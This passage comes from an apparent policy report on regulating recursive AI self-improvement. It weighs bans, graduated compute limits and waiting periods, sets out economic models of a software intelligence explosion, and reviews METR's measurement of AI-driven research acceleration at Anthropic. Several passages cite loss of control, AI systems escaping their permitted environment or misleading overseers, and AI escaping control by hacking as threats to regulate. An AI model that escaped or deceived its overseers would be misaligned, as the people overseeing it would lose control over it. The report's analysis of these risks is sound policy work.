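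Supporters of an early ban can use this argument directly, because Congress can repeal a ban but may not be able to undo a loss of control. However, the OECD points out that the costs of a policy can also be irreversible, as can investments in equipment that has only one use, such as a fishing fleet. A country that banned self-improvement might permanently lose its lead to a rival. But what companies spend on automated research is also hard to recover, which supports the advocates' point that a ban costs least when it comes early.

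The other difficulty is that waiting may not produce the information. *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) explains that Arrow and Fisher assumed knowledge about the consequences of development arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops, which Hanemann calls "independent learning". In the example, suppose instead that the year's delay reveals nothing because nobody can tell whether a loop is safe without running part of it. The government then faces the same odds a year later with a smaller gain, and the expected value of going ahead falls to 0.7 × 8 − 6, or −0.4. It would never allow the loop, although by its own estimates it would have been better off allowing it at the start.

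During a ban, researchers can still improve methods for monitoring AI systems and for checking what a rival's chips are doing. But METR could measure the acceleration at Anthropic only because Anthropic was using AI in its research. Better estimates of r would need company data on how spending divides between staff, computing for experiments and computing for AI workers, and a complete ban would leave little computing for AI workers to record. A small cap would supply some of this evidence while keeping the experiment limited. That is a good argument for a cap as long as a small loop would do little damage if it failed, but a poor one once a single failure could be permanent.

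### Settling the law before or after the conduct

Legal scholars have studied the related question of when lawmakers should decide exactly what a law requires. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) defines a rule as a law whose content is set before anyone acts, and a standard as one whose content is set afterwards, when a court or agency judges what someone did. A ban on AI systems launching their successor's training run is a rule, while a duty to automate research "responsibly" is a standard.

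A graduated limit can be a rule that companies know in advance, just as a bright line can. Tarn, the invented company, may let its agents use 20% of its research computing until the next quarterly review. The regulator can then change the figure, but Tarn knows its limit for the whole quarter. It would have to guess what is allowed only under a condition such as "adequate safeguards".

Kaplow argues that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more for people to interpret and for officials to apply. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires. This favours a prohibition if the loop is fast. Under a prohibition, an engineer at Tarn can tell in a minute whether she is about to let an agent launch a training run, while under a standard she has to predict the view of an agency that has never considered the question. If the agency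 took a year to rule and the acceleration factor were 10, the field would make ten years of ordinary progress before she learned the answer. A penalty imposed afterwards is also no use if the harm can't be reversed.

But the same comparison can favour waiting. To write a rule now, lawmakers would need information that scarcely exists, such as which kinds of automation are dangerous. The effort of getting it would serve very few cases, because only a few companies would have to follow the rule. An article in the National Law Review warns that technical rules quickly fall behind a technology that improves itself. It suggests that regulators identify conduct that must not occur, such as an AI system escaping its permitted environment or misleading its overseers, and let each company show how it prevents this.

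A rule against escape would last longer than a rule about training methods, and it is useful because an escape can happen well before a catastrophe. But it would not cover research that merely goes too fast. The article's other suggestion, which bears more directly on response time, is that each company name a senior person who is responsible for a highly autonomous system and has the authority to pause it, as financial firms name supervisors for their trading systems.

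Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is set from how complex it is. A ban fixed in advance could be as detailed as lawmakers liked, with exemptions for safety research and definitions of each prohibited step. Writing that detail takes time, so lawmakers should do it before the first sign appears.

### What a speed limit changes

A speed limit lengthens the warning, whereas bans and graduated limits have to work within whatever warning there is. If a regulator could hold the acceleration factor to 3, the 36 months of ordinary progress would take at least 12 months, which is just enough for a legislature that needs 12 months to act.

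Amodei's waiting period does this indirectly by spacing out generations of models. Suppose each generation is worth six months of ordinary progress, the danger is six generations away, and automation has cut the time to build each one to 10 days. Without a wait, six generations take 60 days. Anthropic's 14-day wait extends that to nearly five months, a 60-day wait to 14 months, and a 90-day wait to almost 20. On these invented figures, the 60-day and 90-day waits that Amodei recommends for the law would give a legislature time to respond, but the 14-day wait that his company adopted would not. If each generation were worth a full year, the danger would be only three generations away, and even a 90-day wait would leave only 10 months.

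Like a ban, a speed limit has to be in force before the loop becomes fast, so it also has the problem of needing early adoption. It should cost less than a ban if progress is gradual, because a company that already takes many months over each model would lose little by waiting. In the earlier case, where H is 19 times C, suppose a speed limit costs a fifth as much as a ban and averts half as much harm. The speed limit then beats the graduated limit alone once p exceeds about 2%, and a ban beats the speed limit once p exceeds about 8%. If officials would use the extra time well enough to avert nine-tenths of the harm, a ban is better only when p exceeds about 30%.

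The value of a speed limit depends heavily on what people do with the time. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic postponed its next big training run without any incident prompting it, which allowed the company to move staff into security and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. OpenAI had six weeks between the late-May sign and the July attack, and its on-call staff let the evaluation run despite receiving an alert.

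## Whether software progress could speed itself up without new hardware

The chance that a self-improvement loop outruns a graduated limit depends largely on whether software progress can speed itself up while the stock of chips stays fixed. If AI did all the research on AI, better algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers, but the remaining ideas would be harder to find. Economists have adapted a standard model of innovation to work out which effect is stronger, and much of the disagreement comes from the numbers and assumptions they put into the same few equations.

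### The loop as an equation

Let A be the level of AI software, which doubles when the same chips can do twice as much useful AI work, and let L be the amount of research labour. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a model of innovation in which the growth rate of A, written g, depends on both:

g = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here c is a constant, and λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only about 1.4 times as fast, because some of them duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, a team of fixed size makes progress half as fast once software is four times better.

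While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies hire. After full automation, L is the number of AI researchers that the chips can run, so it doubles whenever A does. Putting A in place of L gives the equation that Chan and colleagues use:

g = k × A^(λ−β)

The constant k includes the number of chips. Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, or in other words if r = λ/β is above 1. Solving the equation for time gives

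g(t) = g0 / (1 − (λ − β) × g0 × t)

where g0 is the growth rate at the moment of full automation and t is the time since then.

If r is below 1, the denominator keeps growing and progress slows but never stops. If r is exactly 1, the denominator stays at 1 and software keeps growing at a steady rate. If r is above 1, the denominator shrinks to zero, and the formula gives infinitely fast progress at a finite date. Toby Ord of Oxford University, who wrote *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects progress to become infinitely fast. The date only marks the point by which something missing from the equation must have taken over.

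Suppose Tarn, the invented company, automates all its research when its software is doubling every six months. Its λ is 0.8, and the table shows what happens under three values of β.

| β | r | Pace after one year | Pace after two years | Software improvement over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 times the starting pace | 0.6 times | 9-fold |
| 0.8 | 1 | unchanged | unchanged | 16-fold |
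| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 times | 5.9 times | about 380-fold |

In the last case the formula breaks down after about two years and five months. Even in the first case, where the loop fades, Tarn's software becomes nine times better in two years. So a regulator who learned only that r was below 1 could not conclude that progress would be slow.

An r above 1 doesn't determine the speed either, because the speed depends on the gap between λ and β. If Tarn's λ were 0.4 and its β 0.25, r would still be 1.6, but the pace after two years would be 1.7 times the starting pace instead of 5.9 times.

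The step from A to L is also uncertain. If better software reduces the compute needed to run AI, the number of AI researchers clearly rises in proportion. If it makes AI more capable, it is less clear how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to A in this case too, but call this assumption potentially questionable.

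### Diminishing returns and the evidence on r

Nobody has seen fully automated research, so estimates of r come from years when people did the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that when growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. If the number of researchers in a field doubles once while its software doubles 1.4 times, r is 1.4.

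Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this comparison in 2025 in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by Forethought. One of their sources was an OpenAI study of image recognition, which found that researchers cut the computing power needed to run these systems at a given level of performance to one-eighteenth between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. Across several areas of computer science, they found that software had probably improved faster than the number of researchers had grown, which puts r above 1.

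Later estimates point the same way. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), published by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, estimates r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. But the 90% probability ranges, as Chan and colleagues report them, run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last excludes values below 1, at which the loop would fade.

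Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each field. This leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas also helped, and the estimate of r is wrong if their numbers grew at a different rate. The measure of progress is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of how fast algorithms improve. Their estimates for the main training run range from 1.5-fold a year in small models to threefold a year, and one estimate for the whole process of building a model is tenfold. For the same growth in research effort, replacing the threefold figure with the tenfold one would more than double r. Ho and Whitfill say the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

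All these estimates cover years when companies were also buying far more chips, and some software improvements work only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps big models much more than small ones. Researchers may therefore have credited software with progress that depended on new hardware, in which case r would be lower on a fixed stock of chips than it was in the past.

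Other omissions tend to make estimates of r too low rather than too high. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as better tools for AI agents. They may also undervalue the quality of researchers, since one genius may be able to do work that no number of mediocre researchers could.

In a later Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden try to correct for most of these problems. They start with Epoch's estimate for computer vision and adjust it step by step.

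| Reason for the adjustment | r after it |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also yields more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after training | 4 |
| Chips for experiments stop multiplying | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer exploit ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by 2030 as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

Each step is partly a guess, and the result stays above 1 only because the upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel. The first adjustment, which matters most, assumes that doubling training efficiency is worth as much as running four times as many copies of the AI. Without it, the remaining steps would give about 0.6. Davidson and Houlden also estimated 1 to 2 from gains in running efficiency alone, but they did not lower that estimate to account for fixed chips.

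They estimate a range from 0.4 to 3.6 and a probability of about 60% that progress would speed up further after full automation. The evidence on diminishing returns therefore suggests that the loop is slightly more likely to sustain itself than to fade, but it doesn't justify confidence in either outcome.

### From r to a forecast

Chan and colleagues calculated how long software progress would take to become ten times faster. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's results, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assumed that software first doubles in 4.5 months. Each later doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before, so progress is ten times faster after eight or nine doublings, or about 17 months.

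The result depends heavily on λ. At 1.40, doubling the research workforce would make progress about 2.6 times as fast, but Ord takes λ to be at most 1 because researchers duplicate work and have to coordinate. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, progress would reach a tenfold pace after about 23 months by the same calculation. With Davidson and Houlden's λ of 0.6, reaching that pace would take about three years.

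The calculation is also conservative because it starts from today's pace and leaves out any speedup when AI takes over the research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) in a day. In a test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a person up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an effective workforce of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way, while leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

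Davidson and Houlden do include the jump. Their simulation starts when a company has fully automated its AI research and can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. It assumes that the company's chips do not increase and that nobody pauses the work to check safety or legal risk. They then vary three main quantities:

- the initial speed-up in software progress compared with 2020 to 2024, from 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8
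- r, with a median of 1.2
- the distance to the limits of what software can do, from 6 to 16 further tenfold improvements

The simulation gives about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years would. These are years at the recent pace, when the authors think chips and software each supplied half of the progress. Software progress would therefore have to be six times as fast to fit three years into one without help from chips.

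The headline figures depend almost entirely on the size of the initial speed-up. If the pace stayed at its initial level for the whole year, with no further acceleration, three years of progress would require an initial speed-up of at least 6, and ten years would require at least 20. Under the distribution that Davidson and Houlden chose, the chances of those speed-ups are about 60% and 17%, close to the simulation's unrounded results of 57% and 18%. With their median values, each doubling of software takes about 97% as long as the one before, so r has little effect within a year and matters more for how long the fast period lasts.

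The evidence on the first jump is mostly opinion. Interviewers asked five AI researchers how much such a workforce would speed up overall progress. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times and averaged about 5, which implies a tenfold speed-up in software. When the interviewers asked about each source of improvement separately, the answers implied a 28-fold speed-up. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median, partly because earlier AI systems would already have made some of the easy discoveries.

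The simulation's estimate of how far software can improve before reaching its limits is even more speculative. It starts from an estimate that a person learns over a lifetime with about a ten-thousandth of the computation that training the first fully automated researcher might take. It then adds large guesses for how much better than a brain a learning system could be. The largest gain in training efficiency that Epoch has recorded was about a hundredfold over three years, so the simulation allows for improvements far greater than any so far.

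Three years of progress in one year is an average acceleration factor of 3. In the earlier illustration of warning time, a legislature that needed 12 months to act ran out of time at that factor. If AI has already automated AI research, the 60% figure is therefore a reasonable first estimate of the chance that software progress speeds up too fast for such a legislature to respond. Someone who thinks full automation has a 50% chance of happening while a law is in force would halve the estimate to 30%.

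Davidson and Houlden also ran a version in which AI speeds up research gradually over five years. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one stayed at about 60%. The chance of fitting ten years into one rose to 32%, largely because this version starts with a higher r and more room for improvement. They expect that progress could easily be more than three times as fast over a year and might be ten times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a completely new approach to AI.

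### Whether ideas can replace experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Millions of automated researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. They might also use that time to think harder and run fewer, better experiments.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) frame this as a question about the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily a company can make up for scarce chips with more labour. If σ is above 1, labour can replace chips, and a software explosion needs only r above 1. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of chips caps useful research, however many AI researchers are added. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improves (a negative β). Whitfill and Wu find this implausible because it would mean that human researchers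 alone could set off an explosion.

To estimate σ, they studied how OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek divided their spending between computing power and staff from 2014 to 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies responded by greatly increasing the computing power per employee, computing power and labor are substitutes. This method puts σ at 2.58, which would allow an explosion.

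They then repeated the calculation assuming that the number of experiments close to the size of the largest model is what matters. The largest models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive even as chips got cheaper. The new estimate of σ is −0.10. σ can't be negative in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Better algorithms would not help, since they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for final training runs in the same proportion.

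The data are too limited to show which of the two estimates is right. There are only 27 observations, and the company accounts behind the wage figures cover only some years. A more serious problem is that Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company in every year used one-third as much for research as for training, a ratio that a press report gave for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which experiments took 90% of R&D computing power and final training runs took 10%. Using the wrong ratio would not distort σ if the true ratio stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu say that if it changed, the estimate that rules out an explosion could be badly wrong.

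The main disagreement is over how well small experiments predict what will work in a large model. Whitfill and Wu assume this stays constant. If AI researchers learned to predict a large model's behaviour from ever smaller tests, they could run more useful experiments on the same chips, which would raise the limit that hardware places on software progress. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, but that small experiments may reveal little about ideas that matter only at the largest scale.

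Even a firm ceiling on the speed-up can be high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that with σ at about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of about 30. If labour and chips start with equal weight, the maximum speed-up is 2 raised to the power σ/(1 − σ), which is about 30 when σ is 0.83 but only 2 when σ is 0.5. A legislature would probably have time to respond if progress could at most double in speed, but might not if it could become 30 times faster, although in both cases the loop would eventually run short of chips.

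Davidson and Houlden set σ at exactly 1, between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. They give labour and chips equal weight, so λ has to be more than twice β for progress to accelerate. Their 60% therefore already accounts for a mild shortage of chips, but not a severe one. Ho and Whitfill also made an estimate from company data instead of published papers. According to an automated summary of their post on the Effective Altruism Forum, giving chips a weight of two-thirds cut the returns to labour by a factor of about three, to below 1.

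### Parts of the work that resist automation

The equations for the loop treat software as one quantity that AI improves evenly. In practice AI will probably improve some parts of model-building much faster than others, and Cunningham and colleagues show that this could produce a "growth spurt" that stops.

Suppose training a model at Tarn takes two steps of equal cost, and AI can find better methods for only one of them. If AI cuts the cost of that step by 90%, the total cost falls by only 45%. Even if the step became free, the total would fall only by half. Some steps also have natural limits. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model. During a spurt of progress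 before such limits are reached, regulators would see real acceleration in company data and might reasonably conclude that an explosion had begun.

Whether the spurt continues depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates improvements that make AI more efficient from improvements that let it do new tasks. In its model, a 1% rise in the technology level increases the research that each chip can support by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. The tasks are complements, so progress on some cannot fully make up for a lack of progress on others.

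If μ were zero, better software would supply more AI researchers for the tasks AI could already do, but the tasks that still needed people would hold back progress. If μ were 0.5, a hundredfold improvement in technology would cut the share of tasks that need people to a tenth, for example from 20% to 2%. Cheaper AI is therefore weaker evidence of a coming explosion than AI taking over new kinds of research. The paper leaves out shortages of chips for training and experiments, so its conditions for an explosion are necessary but may not be sufficient.

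Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and others in which automating both software and hardware research can overcome bottlenecks if it happens fast enough. But they acknowledge that there are no data on which tasks will resist automation or for how long.

Training data is a similar constraint. Text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even today's pace of progress after 2028. Companies have avoided the shortage in mathematics and coding by letting models generate their own attempts and learn from which ones succeed. This should also work for much AI research, because a computer can check whether a new method trains a model faster. It works less well in biology, where someone has to run a physical experiment to check a result.

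The difference between fields matters for the rules as well as the forecast. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at most other work. If lawmakers fear an engineered virus, they would have more warning in a narrow acceleration than the software figures suggested. If they fear that AI will escape human control by hacking, they might have little warning, since AI can practise hacking on computers much as it practises coding.

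### The time each generation takes

Under the formula for g(t), each improvement starts to help with the next one immediately. But AI improves in steps, because developers have to train the better system before it can do any research. Ord calls the length of one cycle the generation time, and argues that most earlier models gave it too little weight.

Progress can become infinitely fast by a finite date only if the time between generations falls towards zero quickly enough. Ray Solomonoff, a computer scientist, gave a simple case in 1985. If successive generations take two years, one year, six months and so on, infinitely many fit into four years. But if they take one year, then half a year, then a third, then a quarter, the total has no upper limit, so only finitely many generations can happen before any given date. The pace would then never become infinite, even if each generation brought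 an enormous improvement.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers can shorten the generation time without limit. AI can redesign the tools around a model in seconds, but those tools can only improve so much while the model stays the same. Improving the main training process takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades. He therefore finds it plausible that progress would accelerate while AI shortened the generation time, continue at a fast but steady rate once that time could shrink no further, and then level off.

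This is a good argument against an infinitely fast explosion, but it gives policymakers little reassurance. If the shortest possible generation took a month and each one doubled the level of software, software would improve about 4,000-fold in a year. Ord himself points out that a loop that made research ten times faster, without any further acceleration, would produce a decade of progress every year.

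Davidson and Houlden tested the effect of training time by assuming that companies must halve the length of their training runs each time the pace of progress doubles. Companies use some of their efficiency gains to do this, so progress accelerates more slowly. The results barely changed, with a 57% chance of fitting three years of progress into one and a 19% chance of fitting ten. However, the test assumes that companies can always shorten training by giving up other gains, which Ord doubts. Companies might also avoid the delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run, though nobody knows how far that can go.

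A legal waiting period would set a minimum generation time whatever the values of λ and β. By Ord's theorem, that would rule out infinitely fast progress, though progress could still be very fast.

Ord also challenges the equation's assumption, shared by most models, that the pace of improvement depends on A raised to a fixed power. (He calls this power r. It equals 1 + λ − β, so his values of r cannot be compared with values of λ/β, although the threshold is 1 for both.) He shows that without this assumption, no measurement over a limited period can prove that an explosion is under way or rule one out, because slow growth can later speed up. A measured value above 1 is still evidence for an explosion, but weaker than the formula for g(t) suggests. Near the threshold, small measurement errors would also reverse the forecast.

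Whether AI progress is accelerating can also depend on which of two reasonable measures a regulator picks. For example, chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

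The condition r > 1 applies once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that also covers the period before then. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in human staff or computing power, and show that this requires

r × e > 1

where e is the percentage by which effective research effort rises when the efficiency of AI algorithms improves by 1%. (They split e into two parts, the effect of better algorithms on AI's abilities and the effect of those abilities on research.) After full automation, if the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to software, e is 1 and the condition becomes r > 1. While people still do much of the work, e is smaller. If doubling the efficiency of its algorithms raised Tarn's research effort by 20%, e would be about 0.26, and even an r of 1.6 would leave the product at about 0.4. An estimate of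 r above 1 is therefore no evidence that a self-sustaining loop has already started.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimated how far the loop is from the threshold. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. On their calibration, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code on their own.

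They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The 9% comes from reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, and an engineer who writes code faster does not necessarily make discoveries faster. The 15% depends on the same uncertain estimates of r that appear in the other forecasts. There are no public data on how much computing power companies use to run AI researchers, so nobody outside the companies can correct either figure. The calculation also leaves out the revenue from better AI, which companies spend on more chips. That spending could make progress accelerate even if the software loop alone were too weak to do so.

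The rise in the gain per point may be the more useful finding. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, and Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. On the same calibration, the loop would cross the threshold if the gain rose from 9% to a little over 15%, which could happen while people still did part of the research. The acceleration might be mild at first, but a rule that applied only once a company had removed people from the process would take effect after it had begun.

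## Measurements of AI-driven acceleration inside AI companies

Most of the figures that would show how close the software loop is to sustaining itself are private, but METR saw many of them at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is probably the most detailed outside measurement so far of how much AI speeds up research at an AI company.

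### An outside measurement at Anthropic

METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, how much of the speedup came from AI, and whether anything would stop it. According to thezvi, which quotes the assessment at length, Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models and figures on its training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code output and spending on running AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees and met often with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the acceleration. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

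The main figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's original draws on 37 benchmarks, according to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026) by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Epoch estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability, which puts models that took different tests on one scale. Progress is steady if models gain the same number of points every year. Anthropic applies the method to its own set of tests, which Todd thinks is probably larger, and includes its unreleased models.

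On this index, Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports how much the result changed when METR analysed the scores in other ways. The 1.7 in the table is Anthropic's earlier figure, from its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's 1.9 is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

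| How the acceleration was estimated | Factor |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, with unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier published figure | 1.7 |
| METR's other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

The confidence interval mostly reflects how the scores scatter around a chosen pair of trend lines, but the choice of analysis matters more. A value of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, while 2.9 would mean Anthropic was making nearly three years of progress in one. METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence it could not publish, and the team did not agree on everything, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes.

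The 1.4 figure has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic may really have sped up more than its rivals. But METR had special access only to Anthropic, so if OpenAI or Google had better models in testing, their recent progress would look slower than it was.

### Tasks that a computer can grade

METR's conclusion covers "well-specified tasks", which a computer program or a language model can grade. For example, an engineer at Tarn, the invented company, might ask an agent to make a piece of training code 10% faster without changing its output. If she asks which of Tarn's three research programmes to abandon, nobody can grade the answer for months, and perhaps not even then. METR calls the second kind of work "messy". According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR warns that the acceleration may not extend to it.

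Salvaggio's point about training on checkable tasks applies here too, since scores on such tasks could rise faster than general ability. But METR says that growth in the index has sometimes understated the growth in AI's real effects.

The restriction matters less for the software loop than for forecasts about hospitals or factories, because much of the work of making a model cheaper to train can be clearly scored. Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's, which depends more on difficult mathematics, so he would watch Anthropic's index for early signs of a loop. But a loop that runs without people would also need AI to choose its research questions, and a high score on well-specified tasks is weak evidence that it can do so.

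### Other explanations for the faster pace

The acceleration surprised METR because discoveries get harder to make and progress depends on a growing supply of computing power, so a faster pace should require much more of some other input. METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before. It tentatively estimates that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

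If Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI use accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, AI use alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. If the true acceleration is 1.4 times, the same share implies that AI use alone would have made progress about 1.3 times as fast.

Ruling out training compute doesn't rule out the chips that companies need to run the agents that write code and launch experiments. Companies use far more of this computing power than their customers do, something like 10,000 times as much according to the forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes. Dean Ball's objection that Anthropic's progress relies on a rapidly growing supply of chips applies here. Suppose Tarn triples the computing power for its agents in a year and its research pace doubles. AI has caused the doubling, but Tarn would have to keep buying chips to repeat it. METR's 80%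 therefore does not measure whether a software-only feedback loop would sustain itself. METR did see Anthropic's spending on agents, but outsiders would need those figures over time, and matching ones for experiments, to separate the effect of better AI from the effect of more computing power.

Anthropic may also have been catching up with its competitors. Todd suggested this in May, when Anthropic's new model, Mythos Preview, seemed to make six months of progress in two on the company's index. A reader of his article pointed out that Ramez Naam had converted the model's scores to Epoch's scale to compare Mythos with OpenAI's and Google's models, and on that scale it was roughly on trend. Suppose the industry's best model gains 14 points a year, and one company's models also gained 14 a year until recently. If that company starts a year six points behind the leader and ends level, it gains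 20 points. Its own index would show an acceleration factor of 1.4, although the frontier moved no faster than before.

Epoch's later data fit this account. In September 2026 Epoch reported that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. Between OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the score rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year, which is a slight acceleration at most. Also in September, Naam argued in "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?" that OpenAI's results on real research tasks were flat. He was writing before METR published, and Epoch mostly scores released models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the acceleration METR found depends on three unreleased models, whose training finished between July and October. If METR is right, Epoch's index should rise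 faster once models that good are released.

The acceleration might instead come from companies spending more of their computing budgets on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from which attempts succeed. This could speed up progress for a year or two without any feedback loop. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay about METR's other main measure, the length of task that a model can complete, finds that this length has recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The essay predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of those budgets. A company can easily increase its spending on a useful method tenfold when the method takes up 1% of its budget, but not when it takes up half. METR had figures for training compute in each area, however, so it would probably have noticed a shift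 large enough to explain most of the acceleration.

METR also concedes that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case any acceleration factor measured against that period would overstate how unusual the current pace is.

### Anthropic's own accounts of its progress

Before METR had this access, outsiders relied mainly on what Anthropic published. In May 2026 METR reviewed part of the company's February risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed with this conclusion based on its own tests and the absence of any public report of such automation, but it did not think Anthropic's evidence supported it. The company had surveyed too few employees, offered them too few possible answers, and counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility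 that AI could substantially speed up research well before automating all of it.

Most of the evidence was also private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and the staff survey, which Anthropic only summarised.

Anthropic's August report had a similar problem. The company wrote publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which the company's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to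 tell 1.97 from 2, so the public wording was accurate, but it was much less informative than the private estimate. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

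Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day METR published. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his defence of the redactions, which was that the details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks.

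McCandlish's argument is reasonable because the evidence that best explains an acceleration is also the best guide to copying it. But METR admits the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though it depends on them for access and free use of their models. The newsletter thezvi supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see the evidence without competitors seeing it.

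### From faster employees to a faster company

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR does. In February 2026 the company's researchers reported a median twofold gain from Opus 4.6, according to Todd, and their average for Mythos Preview was about fourfold. By October, those using Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, which The Indian Express notes was double their figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these informal Slack polls very weak evidence.

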